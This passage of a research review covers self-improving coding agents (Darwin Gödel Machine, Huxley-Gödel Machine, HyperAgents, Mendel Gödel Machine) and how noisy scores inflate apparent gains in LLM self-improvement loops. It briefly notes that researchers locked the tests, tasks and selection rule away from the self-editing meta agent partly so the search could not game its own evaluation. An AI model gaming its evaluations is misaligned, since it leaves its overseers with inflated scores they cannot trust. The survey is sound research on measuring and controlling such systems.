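| Fixed meta agent, like ADAS | 39.0 | 28.0 |
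| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The search without an archive barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot. But it always edits its latest working version, even when that version is worse than the one before, so it lacks selection as well as an archive. The greedy search is a better test of whether weak versions are worth exploring. The full search beat it by 10 points on SWE-bench and by 8 points on Polyglot, or four of the 50 tasks.

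Each reduced version has one score, with no measure of how much it would vary between runs. The plots for SWE-bench show a single run of each search. On Polyglot, three runs of the full search averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. So 38.0% was not an unusually lucky result, and an 8-point lead is large compared with this variation. The greedy search may vary more, though, because everything it produces depends on a few early choices.

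Running each SWE-bench experiment three times would have cost about $126,000. One full run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000. The full search therefore had more than twice the budget of either baseline for the same number of iterations. One likely reason is that 51% of its new versions could still edit code, compared with 33% in each baseline, so more of them went on to the longer tests. With equal budgets, the baselines could have run for longer, but this might not have helped much, since the search with a fixed meta agent made most of its gains early.

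The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent is more direct evidence for stepping stones. It includes two versions, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A greedy search would have discarded both. But the standard error on 60 tasks is about 6 points, so either version may have been as good as its parent and scored lower by chance. An archive helps either way, because it keeps versions that are useful despite being weak as well as versions that only look weak.

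### Do the edits work elsewhere?

The researchers also tried the evolved agents with other models and on other tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting harness solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%. The newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the starting harness, which suggests that the crude editing tool was limiting both.

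Improvements from Polyglot transferred less well between models. The harness evolved with o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Each gain is about three of the 225 tasks, well within the noise. *Darwin Gödel Machine* nevertheless presents these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models.

Transfer between benchmarks was uneven too. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files, while most Polyglot tasks involve writing a solution in one file. This may be why evolving on SWE-bench produced more widely useful editing tools.

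All of these results come from 2025 and from models that are now old. They show that an open-ended search could repair a weak harness, but they are weak evidence of how much it would add to a good harness around a current model.

### The gap on Polyglot

The search on Polyglot scored versions on 50 tasks. Afterwards, the researchers tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark. HyperAgents, the later system from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, used the same 50 tasks, so its median results over five runs offer a comparison:

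| Tasks solved (%) | 50 tasks used in the search | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DGM, starting agent | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| DGM, best agent | 38.0 | 30.7 |
| HyperAgents, starting agent | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| HyperAgents, best agent | 34.0 | 26.7 |

The DGM's starting agent did about equally well on the 50 tasks that guided the search and on the full benchmark, which suggests that the 50 tasks were not unusually easy. The best agent scored 7.3 points higher on the 50 tasks than on the full benchmark. Some of this gap may be luck, because the search picked the top scorer, and some may be overfitting. The full benchmark includes the 50 tasks, so the gap between them and unseen tasks is probably wider. If the agent solved the same 19 of the 50 both times, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%.

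These figures don't prove that selection caused the gap. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Two sets of tasks can also be equally hard for a weak agent but differ in difficulty for a better one. In HyperAgents, the best agent had the same gap of 7.3 points, but the starting agent had a gap of 5.6 points before any selection.

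Rerunning the best agent on the 50 tasks would help separate luck from overfitting, since only the lucky part of the score would tend to disappear. The DGM still more than doubled the starting agent's score on the full benchmark, so much of the improvement was real.

### Judging a version by its descendants

The DGM assumes that a version with a high score will make a good parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, instead judges a version by how its descendants do. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, borrow the biological term clade for a version together with all its descendants. What they would ideally like to know is how good the best agent in a clade will be when the search ends. They estimate this from the tests so far:

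clade score = tests passed by the whole clade / tests attempted by the whole clade

Suppose version A has passed 12 of 20 tests and its children have passed 12 of 30. Version B has passed 10 of 20, and its children have passed 20 of 30. A leads by 60% to 50% on their own results, but B leads by 60% to 48% on their clade scores, which include their children's tests. The clade scores are also less noisy because each is based on 50 tests instead of 20.

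HGM doesn't simply pick the clade with the highest score. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against using ones that already look good. For each clade, it draws a random number from a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is given the passes and failures so far:

Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures))

The version whose clade gets the highest draw becomes the parent. A clade with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes wins even if its score is mediocre. The factor τ grows as the budget runs out, which narrows all the distributions and makes the search favour the clades with the highest scores.

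HGM also separates making new versions from testing them. The DGM gives every new version a fixed block of tests, while HGM runs one version on one task at a time. After N tests, HGM creates a new version only if N^0.6 is at least the number of versions it already has. After 800 tests, it has about 55 versions, with an average of fewer than 15 tests each. It chooses which version to test next by Thompson sampling on each version's own results, so weak versions soon stop using up the budget.

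HGM chooses the final agent by a low percentile of each version's distribution rather than by its average, because a version could have a perfect average after only three tests. At the 1st percentile, a version that passed 3 of 3 tests gets 0.32, while one that passed 40 of 60 gets about 0.52.

The name comes from a theorem about the original Gödel machine. Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a search that knew the true value of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every edit uses the same amount. HGM only estimates this value, so the theorem motivates the approach but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

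In finished searches on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the scores that SICA and the DGM used to choose parents correlated at 0.44 and 0.29 with the best result among a version's descendants. HGM's clade scores correlated at 0.78. To avoid circularity, the researchers left out the branch that contained the best descendant. These correlations give more weight to versions that were tested more, and HGM's lead is smaller when every version counts equally, with 0.51 for HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM. Each method was also measured on its own search, so the correlations cover different versions.

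The researchers then gave all three methods the same starting agent and a limit of 800 tests. For SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 Mini did the tasks. For Polyglot, two open Qwen models took these roles.

| | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | Processor hours | Polyglot (%) | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | | 20.3 | |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
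| DGM | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

HGM's lead over the DGM is about two tasks on each benchmark, which is well within the noise. The saving in processor time is much larger. Part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel without waiting for a whole batch to finish. It doesn't come from running fewer tests, since all three methods had the same limit.

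A larger search gives better evidence that HGM can improve an agent. It ran 8,000 tests across all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised GPT-5 Mini's score by 8.2 points, from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the 207 tasks of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that were not part of the search, the score rose by 5.3 points, from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a human-designed harness, scored 39.6% on these new tasks with the same model, solving one fewer than HGM's agent. This supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that the search reached human-level agent design, at least for this model and benchmark.

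### Letting the search edit its own editing procedure

In the DGM, a coding agent edits its own code, but o1 diagnoses the agent's failures using fixed instructions written by people. These instructions also assume that the agent's job is coding. HyperAgents removes this restriction by putting two agents into one editable program. A task agent does the work that the benchmark scores, and a meta agent edits the program, including its own code.

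The first meta agent receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. It has access to earlier versions, their results, and the number of iterations left. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the rest of the search close to the DGM's, including an archive and a rule that selects parents based on their score and number of children.

They tested the system on two kinds of work besides coding. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that tells a simulated robot what to aim for during training. The search used a walking task, but the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores over five runs:

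| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| HyperAgents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| HyperAgents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| HyperAgents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The paper-review scores make the difference look larger than it is. A coin flip would be right about half the time, and the starting agent scored zero only because it didn't give its answers in the required format. A median of zero means that most runs never fixed the formatting. The 95% confidence interval for the search without an archive is 0 to 0.56, so at least one of its runs probably did fix it.

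HyperAgents did significantly better than both of its reduced versions on both tasks. Its lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not significant, so the evidence supports the narrower claim that the system doesn't need its search adapted by hand. On robot rewards, HyperAgents usually found functions that made the robot jump, while the adapted DGM often found ones that only made it stand tall.

The researchers also tested whether the meta agent had become better at improving other agents. They froze meta agents from the earlier runs and gave them 50 iterations to improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad maths problems. The median score stayed at 0 with the original meta agent, but reached 0.62 with an evolved meta agent and the original task agent. Transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.10. Unlike SICA's rising scores, this result compares meta agents from a shared starting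 point, in a field that neither had worked on.

But the advantage mostly disappeared when the search ran longer. After 200 iterations with meta agents that could keep changing, runs that started with evolved agents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, which was not a significant difference. Starting with evolved agents seems to have sped up the search without clearly improving its final result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

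The evolved meta agents invented a program that tracks scores across versions and a memory for notes about what to try next. In one note, a meta agent described version 55 as the most accurate at paper review, with 63%, and version 64 as better balanced, with 61%. The test had about 100 papers, so the two versions differ by about two papers. A meta agent that treats such a small difference as real may base its next edit on noise, and if its own procedure is editable, it can pass that mistake on to later versions.

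The meta agent cannot change some parts of the system, including the tests, the tasks, the model and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept these fixed partly to prevent the search from gaming its own evaluation.

### Comparing runs before making an edit

HGM changes which version becomes the parent, but each edit still starts from one failed run. The Mendel Gödel Machine, or MGM, keeps HGM's rules for choosing parents and sometimes gives the agent two runs to compare before it edits itself. It makes three kinds of edit:

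- Clonal mutation uses one failed run, as the DGM and HGM do.
- Reaction-norm mutation uses two runs of the same agent on different tasks, at least one of them a failure. A mistake that appears in both is more likely to come from the harness than from one odd task.
- Cross-lineage hybridization uses runs of two different agents on the same task. If one succeeded, the other looks for what it did differently and adapts that behaviour to its own code. It doesn't copy the code directly.

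These comparisons need no extra tests because the archive already contains the runs. MGM is more likely to test agents on tasks that at least one agent has failed, so that different agents are tested on some of the same tasks.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* explains the benefit with a simple model. A harness has L features, d of which are faulty, and each task depends on k of them. The agent succeeds only if all k work, which happens with a probability of about

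((L − d)/L)^k

An agent with 50 features, 10 of them faulty, succeeds about 33% of the time if each task depends on five features. After one failure, any of that task's five features could be at fault. If a second failure has the same cause and its task shares only two features with the first, the fault must be in one of those two. But if the failures have different causes, comparing them leads the agent to the wrong features. The simulations assume that comparisons make a successful repair more likely, so they show what would follow from this advantage but are not evidence that real agents have it.

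The main experiments used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 200 tests and 24 edits for each method. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and MGM raised it to 78.3%, solving three more tasks than HGM. The gap was much larger on the Polyglot subset, where HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and MGM raised it to 93.2%.

MGM scored 79.7% on Polyglot without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization, while HGM, which uses neither, scored 77.9%. Each kind of comparison seems to add little or nothing by itself, yet the two together add 15 points. They may work unusually well in combination, or the runs may have differed by chance. The paper says that cost limited the number of independent runs, and it would take more of them to tell which explanation is right.

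Part of MGM's improvement on Polyglot carried over to other benchmarks. On a subset of SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the starting agent scored 41.7%, HGM's Polyglot agent 43.3% and MGM's 55.0%. On a subset of the harder SWE-bench Pro, the scores were 16.7%, 13.3% and 26.7%. About a quarter to a third of MGM's 42-point gain on Polyglot therefore carried over, while HGM's 27-point gain brought almost no benefit elsewhere. MGM's Polyglot result is unlikely to be only luck, although the scores don't show which kind of edit was responsible.

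### More versions, more lucky scores

Old versions are only code and records, so keeping them costs almost nothing. Exploring them is expensive, because every edit to a weak version uses an editing session and a set of tests that could have gone to the current best, and most weak versions lead to nothing useful. At the prices in the DGM experiment, testing one version on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. The same money could have bought a second measurement of a promising version.

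An archive limits the damage from a lucky score when the search chooses parents. In a greedy search, a version that scored well by chance remains the only parent until another version beats its inflated score. In the DGM, such a version is more likely to be chosen as a parent, but that likelihood falls as it produces children. In HGM, its descendants' results gradually outweigh its own.

The final choice of one best agent is less protected against lucky scores, and a larger archive makes a very lucky score more likely. About 41 of the DGM's 80 new versions on SWE-bench could still edit code. If all 41 had a true success rate of 40% and their errors were independent, the highest score on 60 tasks would typically be around 54%. The real effect is probably smaller, because all versions attempt the same tasks and so their errors are not fully independent. The DGM's third stage of testing reduces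 it further by cutting the standard error to about 3.5 points. But only versions that scored well on the first 60 tasks reach that stage, and those tasks make up nearly a third of the 200 used there, so some of the early luck carries over.

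## How does a noisy score mislead selection?

Lucky scores can distort a search even without a large archive. Each score is about as likely to be too low as too high, but picking the highest one favours candidates that scored too high by chance. This upward bias, called the winner's curse, makes progress look greater than it is and can lead the search to keep harmful changes.

### Older forms of the winner's curse

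The name comes from bidding. Suppose several builders estimate the cost of the same job, each with some error, and the lowest bid wins the contract. The winner has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money, even if the builders' estimates are right on average.

Choosing between projects raises the same problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. The disappointment grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Among four equally good agents whose scores each have a standard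 error of 7 points, the best score will be about 7 points too high on average.

Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the highest estimate can't underestimate its option's true value on average. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is no higher than B's, so W's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero, so W's error can't average less than zero.

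The bias is largest when the options are equally good. If one option is far better than the rest, it nearly always wins, and its estimate is almost unbiased. But the bias shrinks slowly as the options differ more. With three options spaced one standard error apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard errors on average, and with a spacing of two standard errors it is too high by 0.21. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures in a correction, because a mistake in their original simulation had made the bias at these spacings look less than half as large.

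The option with the highest estimate can still be the best choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, explains that the mistake is expecting too much from that option. This mistake matters in an evolutionary search because the search uses the winner's score again to decide whether to replace the incumbent.

Plant and animal breeders have a formula for how much of a selected parent's advantage will reappear in its offspring. The breeder's equation is

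R = h² × S

where S is how far the selected parents exceed the population average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritability of the trait, roughly the share of its variation that parents pass on. If a breeder selects plants that are 10 cm taller than average and h² is 0.4, their offspring will be about 4 cm taller than average. The other 6 cm came from things like good soil, which the offspring don't inherit.

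Noise can also make an evolution strategy rank candidates in the wrong order, as *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) describes. Averaging several evaluations of each candidate makes this less likely.

### How much of a winner's lead is real

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies these ideas to searches in which a language model proposes the changes. Suppose the model writes K candidates in each round, and the search compares each one with the incumbent on the same n tasks. A candidate's true effect is the change in accuracy it would bring over unlimited tasks. Across candidates, true effects have mean μ and standard deviation s. If most proposals do harm, μ is negative. The measured effect is the true effect plus an error with standard deviation e.

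The simplest version of the model assumes that all these quantities follow normal distributions and that the candidates' errors are independent of each other. The reliability of the measured effects is then

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

h² is the share of the variation in candidates' scores that comes from real differences between them, and it plays the same role as heritability. If h² is 0.14, a candidate that scores 10 points above the average proposal is truly about 1.4 points better.

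The measured effects have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The highest of K measured effects will on average be κ_K standard deviations above μ, where κ₄ is about 1.03 and κ₁₆ about 1.77. Only a share h² of that lead is real. The rest is overstatement, the amount by which the measured gain exceeds the true gain:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ_K

The model also gives the best rule for accepting a candidate in a single round. A candidate with a measured effect of x has an expected true effect of μ + h²(x − μ). Accepting it makes sense only if this is above zero, which requires

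x > −μ × e² / s²

Greedy acceptance sets the threshold at zero. When the score is noisy, zero is the best threshold only if proposals neither help nor harm on average.

### An example with 40 tasks

Suppose a proposer writes four candidates per round, with μ = −3 points and s = 2 points. Each candidate gets a different result from the incumbent on about 10% of tasks, so the difference between them has a variance of about 0.10 per task. With 40 tasks, e is √(0.10/40) = 0.05, or 5 points. The table compares this search with one that uses 640 tasks:

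| | 40 tasks | 640 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, e (points) | 5 | 1.25 |
| Reliability, h² | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Winner's measured effect, on average | +2.5 | −0.6 |
| Winner's true effect, on average | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| Best acceptance threshold | 19 | 1.2 |

With 40 tasks, the highest-scoring of the four candidates measures 2.5 points better than the incumbent on average but is actually 2.2 points worse. These averages include winners that score below the incumbent. Greedy acceptance keeps a winner only if its measured effect is positive, which happens in about three rounds out of four. The winners it keeps measure 4.1 points better on average but are actually about 2.0 points worse. Filtering by the measured score increases the overstatement because it removes the candidates that were unlucky.

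The best threshold is 19 points, which a candidate would pass about once in 10,000 rounds, so in practice this search should stop. With 640 tasks, the threshold falls to 1.2 points and a candidate passes in about one round out of seven, but scoring the candidates takes 2,560 runs per round instead of 160.

The threshold depends heavily on s, the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects. If s were 7 points instead of 2, the threshold with 40 tasks would fall from 19 points to 1.5. In Hu and Tang's experiments, s ranged from 0.6 to 9.5 points depending on the model and the task, so a developer who guessed s could easily set the threshold far too high or too low.

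Assuming independent errors makes the winner's curse look larger than it is. All four candidates are compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to be hard for the incumbent, all four look better. This shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins. Hu and Tang's full model separates it from the errors specific to each candidate, which made up roughly half of the error variance in their data. If half the error variance in the 40-task example is shared, the overstatement falls from 4.8 to 3.2 points. The average winner still appears to improve performance by 1.2 points when it actually reduces it by 2.0.

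### What happened when models rewrote their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the model on searches in which a language model improves its own instructions. Most searches used the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. In each round, the language model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types by the answer they seek (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77), and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). Each search began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question."

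In some runs, the researchers also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items, enough to measure its effect with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round candidates beat the original sentence. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of candidates improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and the task. The average effect of these later candidates was negative in every setting, from −0.2 to −13.5 points, and stronger proposers made little difference. The negative μ in the example is therefore realistic, at least for short instructions.

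For the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run and used new held-out items. They ran greedy acceptance eight times in each of four settings and used the same selection set in every round. The table gives the averages in percentage points. Inflation is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

| | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
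|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B model, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so a developer who saw only the selection score would have thought the search was working.

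A larger selection set clearly improved the final instruction only on TREC. On the other two tasks, the searches found little improvement with either set size.

Using values of μ and s from earlier pilot runs, the model predicted the average size of the winner's curse well. It applies most directly to changes accepted in the first round, before the search has reused its selection set. With 16 items, the measured gains of those changes exceeded their held-out gains by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. Its predictions were less accurate for individual settings. For the 1.5B model, the predicted gap on TREC was 5.9 points and the observed gap was 1.9, while on Banking77 the predicted gap was 7.0 points and the observed gap was 12.9. Each of these comparisons is based on only four to six accepted changes.

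Developers usually start with something better than a single sentence, so Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from instructions it had already improved in an earlier search. With 16 items, the selection score rose 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell 1.5 points on TREC and rose 0.2 on Banking77. With 256 items, the selection score rose 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose 4.6 and 2.0. They added half of these runs after seeing results from the other half, so the comparison is exploratory.

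None of these experiments involved agents or coding tasks. Agents' results vary more between runs, and this extra noise would make the winner's curse larger if the candidates' true effects stayed the same.

### The same bias in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also ran two of the prompt optimisers described earlier, with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and Qwen3.8-27B writing the prompts. Both optimisers use a validation set as their selection set. The table compares the average gains over five runs, in points, on the validation set and on the 600 held-out items. The GEPA figures are for a budget of 2,250 evaluations.

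| | Validation gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Validation gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA's validation scores overstated the improvement by 26 points on TREC and 19 on Banking77. GEPA's published results come from separate test questions, so this doesn't undermine them, but a developer who runs GEPA on a small validation set can't assume the final score is accurate. The overstatement was about as large when GEPA started from a strong prompt. With 16 items, validation scores rose by 25 points on both tasks, while held-out accuracy rose by 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

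GEPA's prompts were no better with 256 validation items than with 16. Scoring a prompt on a smaller set takes fewer evaluations, which leaves more for new prompts. After 2,250 evaluations, the searches with 16 items had collected an average of 91 prompts, compared with 9 for those with 256 items. The extra candidates seem to have made up for the less accurate scores.

MIPROv2 ran 24 trials with each set, so it didn't search more with the smaller one. On TREC, the larger set roughly doubled MIPROv2's held-out gain but took 16 times as much evaluation. A set of 16 items also produces many ties, because scores can change only in steps of 6.25 points. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine prompts tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 returned the original prompt because it had tested it first.

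### Lock-in

The model assumes that each round uses new tasks, but most searches reuse the same ones. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 50%, but it scores 60% on the selection set because it happens to suit those tasks. A candidate with a true accuracy of 55% and average luck will score 55%, and the search will reject it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, where an incumbent kept partly by luck blocks better candidates. In this example, the incumbent's luck acts as an acceptance threshold of 10 points. Candidates are rewrites of the incumbent, so they may share some of its luck, which would lower the threshold.

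The experiments fit this account. With 16 items, the incumbent's inflation relative to that of the starting instruction rose from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. Once the search had replaced the starting instruction, the measured gains of newly accepted changes were too high by 5.2 points on average, less than the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh tasks. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because a candidate's measured gain is smaller when the incumbent's score is already too high. But the experiments did not separate lock-in from other possible causes.

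It is also unclear how much improvement lock-in prevents. In the runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, 61% of first-round candidates beat the incumbent on the selection set, but only 1.7% did so in rounds 11 to 20. Of these later candidates, 16% beat the incumbent on the held-out items, so greedy acceptance may have rejected many improvements. But only 2.3% beat it by more than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement, so many of the smaller gains may not have been real.

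Drawing new tasks for every round would prevent the incumbent's luck on one set from carrying over to the next comparison. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items. Over three runs of each kind, greedy acceptance kept 33 changes with new tasks, compared with 16 on a fixed set, and the average held-out gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. When most proposals do harm, an incumbent's inflated score can help by making it harder for bad candidates to win. But this was a small test in a single setting, and the runs with new tasks also had fewer valid candidates per round.

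Research on evolution strategies has found a similar trade-off. A search can store its parent's score or measure it again in every round, which *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) calls single-evaluation and re-evaluation. *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment* shows that a stored score tends to be too high, so fewer candidates succeed and the search goes for long periods without progress. Yet in the same analysis, this overvaluation also improved the search's overall performance on a simple mathematical problem. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) reports similar results for another simple algorithm. At the highest noise level, the version that re-evaluated its parent completed all its runs within the time limit only on the smallest problem, while the version with stored scores could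 also solve larger ones.

Re-evaluating an agent removes only some of the luck in its score. For example, when the skill search SkillNEO reruns its incumbent, the model samples new answers to the same tasks, so an incumbent that happens to suit those tasks keeps its advantage.

### PACE: asking for stronger evidence

Another response to noise is to make candidates harder to accept. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares greedy acceptance to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes every positive result. PACE replaces it with a statistical test that works like a series of bets:

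1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, move on to the next task.
3. If only one succeeds, bet half the wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, reject it.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This bound holds even if someone checks the result after every task and stops when it looks good, which would invalidate an ordinary test, so PACE can accept a clearly better candidate early. Still, even a candidate that never loses needs eight wins, because seven bring the wealth to only 17.1.

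The guarantee covers each candidate separately, so a search that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept up to five on average. The guarantee also assumes that the search chose the candidate before testing it and that the tasks are new. Hu and Tang point out that it no longer holds if the search first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the tasks in later rounds.

Shawn tested PACE on prompts for small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 problems for selection and 120 others to check whether accepted changes helped. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove for a large gain. On grade-school maths, greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the 120 problems. In all five runs, PACE kept only the removal of the harmful instruction. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model,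 both rules led to the same final accuracy. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained an average of 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that Shawn does not treat the difference as reliable. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations, because it could stop early.

The other experiment contained no large improvement to find, and the model sampled its answers at random, as deployed agents usually do. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run on the same maths problems, and at least 72% of them did not help. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the two larger models showed either no loss or one too variable to be clear. PACE accepted less than one change per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

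An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to have come from requiring stronger evidence rather than from the betting method. That requirement can also exclude real improvements. When Shawn planted a milder instruction, whose removal could raise the score by about 18 points, greedy acceptance gained all 18 and PACE gained 14.

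### Do stricter rules improve whole searches?

Shawn's experiments had either one large improvement or none. Hu and Tang tested stricter rules in searches where the number and size of the possible improvements were unknown. In their main study, they compared greedy acceptance with three alternatives, each of which first picks the most promising of the four candidates:

- McNemar's test counts only the items on which the candidate and incumbent get different results. It accepts the candidate if a fair coin would produce at least as many wins less than 5% of the time. Five wins and no losses are enough, but six wins and one loss are not.
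- Select-then-confirm chooses the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- The Bayes gate uses estimates of μ and s from a pilot run to calculate each candidate's expected true effect. It accepts the best candidate if both its expected effect and its measured effect are positive.

The Bayes gate combines each noisy estimate with what the decision maker expected beforehand, as Smith and Winkler proposed to remedy the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply those expectations. Hu and Tang obtained theirs by scoring every candidate in earlier runs on 600 items, far more measurement than is practical in a typical search.

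The table gives the average held-out gain over eight runs, in points, with 16 selection items:

| | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B model, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

No alternative reliably beat greedy acceptance. Averaged across the four settings, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the Bayes gate runs from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better, so the gate probably has no useful advantage under these conditions. With 64 items, the results were again mixed, and no rule was best in every setting.

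Hu and Tang did not run the published version of PACE over whole searches. In smaller exploratory experiments, they used a similar test that adjusts the size of its bets. With the 1.5B model and 16 items on TREC, this test accepted nothing in three runs, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, the test gained 16.0 points and greedy acceptance gained 17.8. On Banking77, greedy acceptance lost 5.4 points with 16 items and 3.6 with 64. The betting test avoided these losses by accepting nothing.

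A strict rule can miss the large improvements available early in a search. On TREC, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction usually helps, but 16 items are rarely enough for it to pass McNemar's test. The test accepted only two changes across eight runs with the 1.5B model and one across eight runs with the 7B model. Select-then-confirm has a similar problem because it splits the 16 items in half, leaving eight to choose a candidate and eight to check it.

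Stricter rules did better than greedy acceptance when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on new items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average Bayes gate decision was 0.77 points better than the greedy one. PACE also avoided the loss but gained only 0.02 points per decision, which is almost nothing. The Bayes gate did better mainly because it accepted a candidate in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. It was no better at separating good changes from bad ones, since more than half of the changes it accepted still did harm.

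The advantage may have disappeared over whole searches because greedy acceptance already rejects most later candidates when a search reuses its selection set. Those candidates have to beat the incumbent's inflated score, so a rule that works mainly by rejecting more of them improves less on greedy acceptance.

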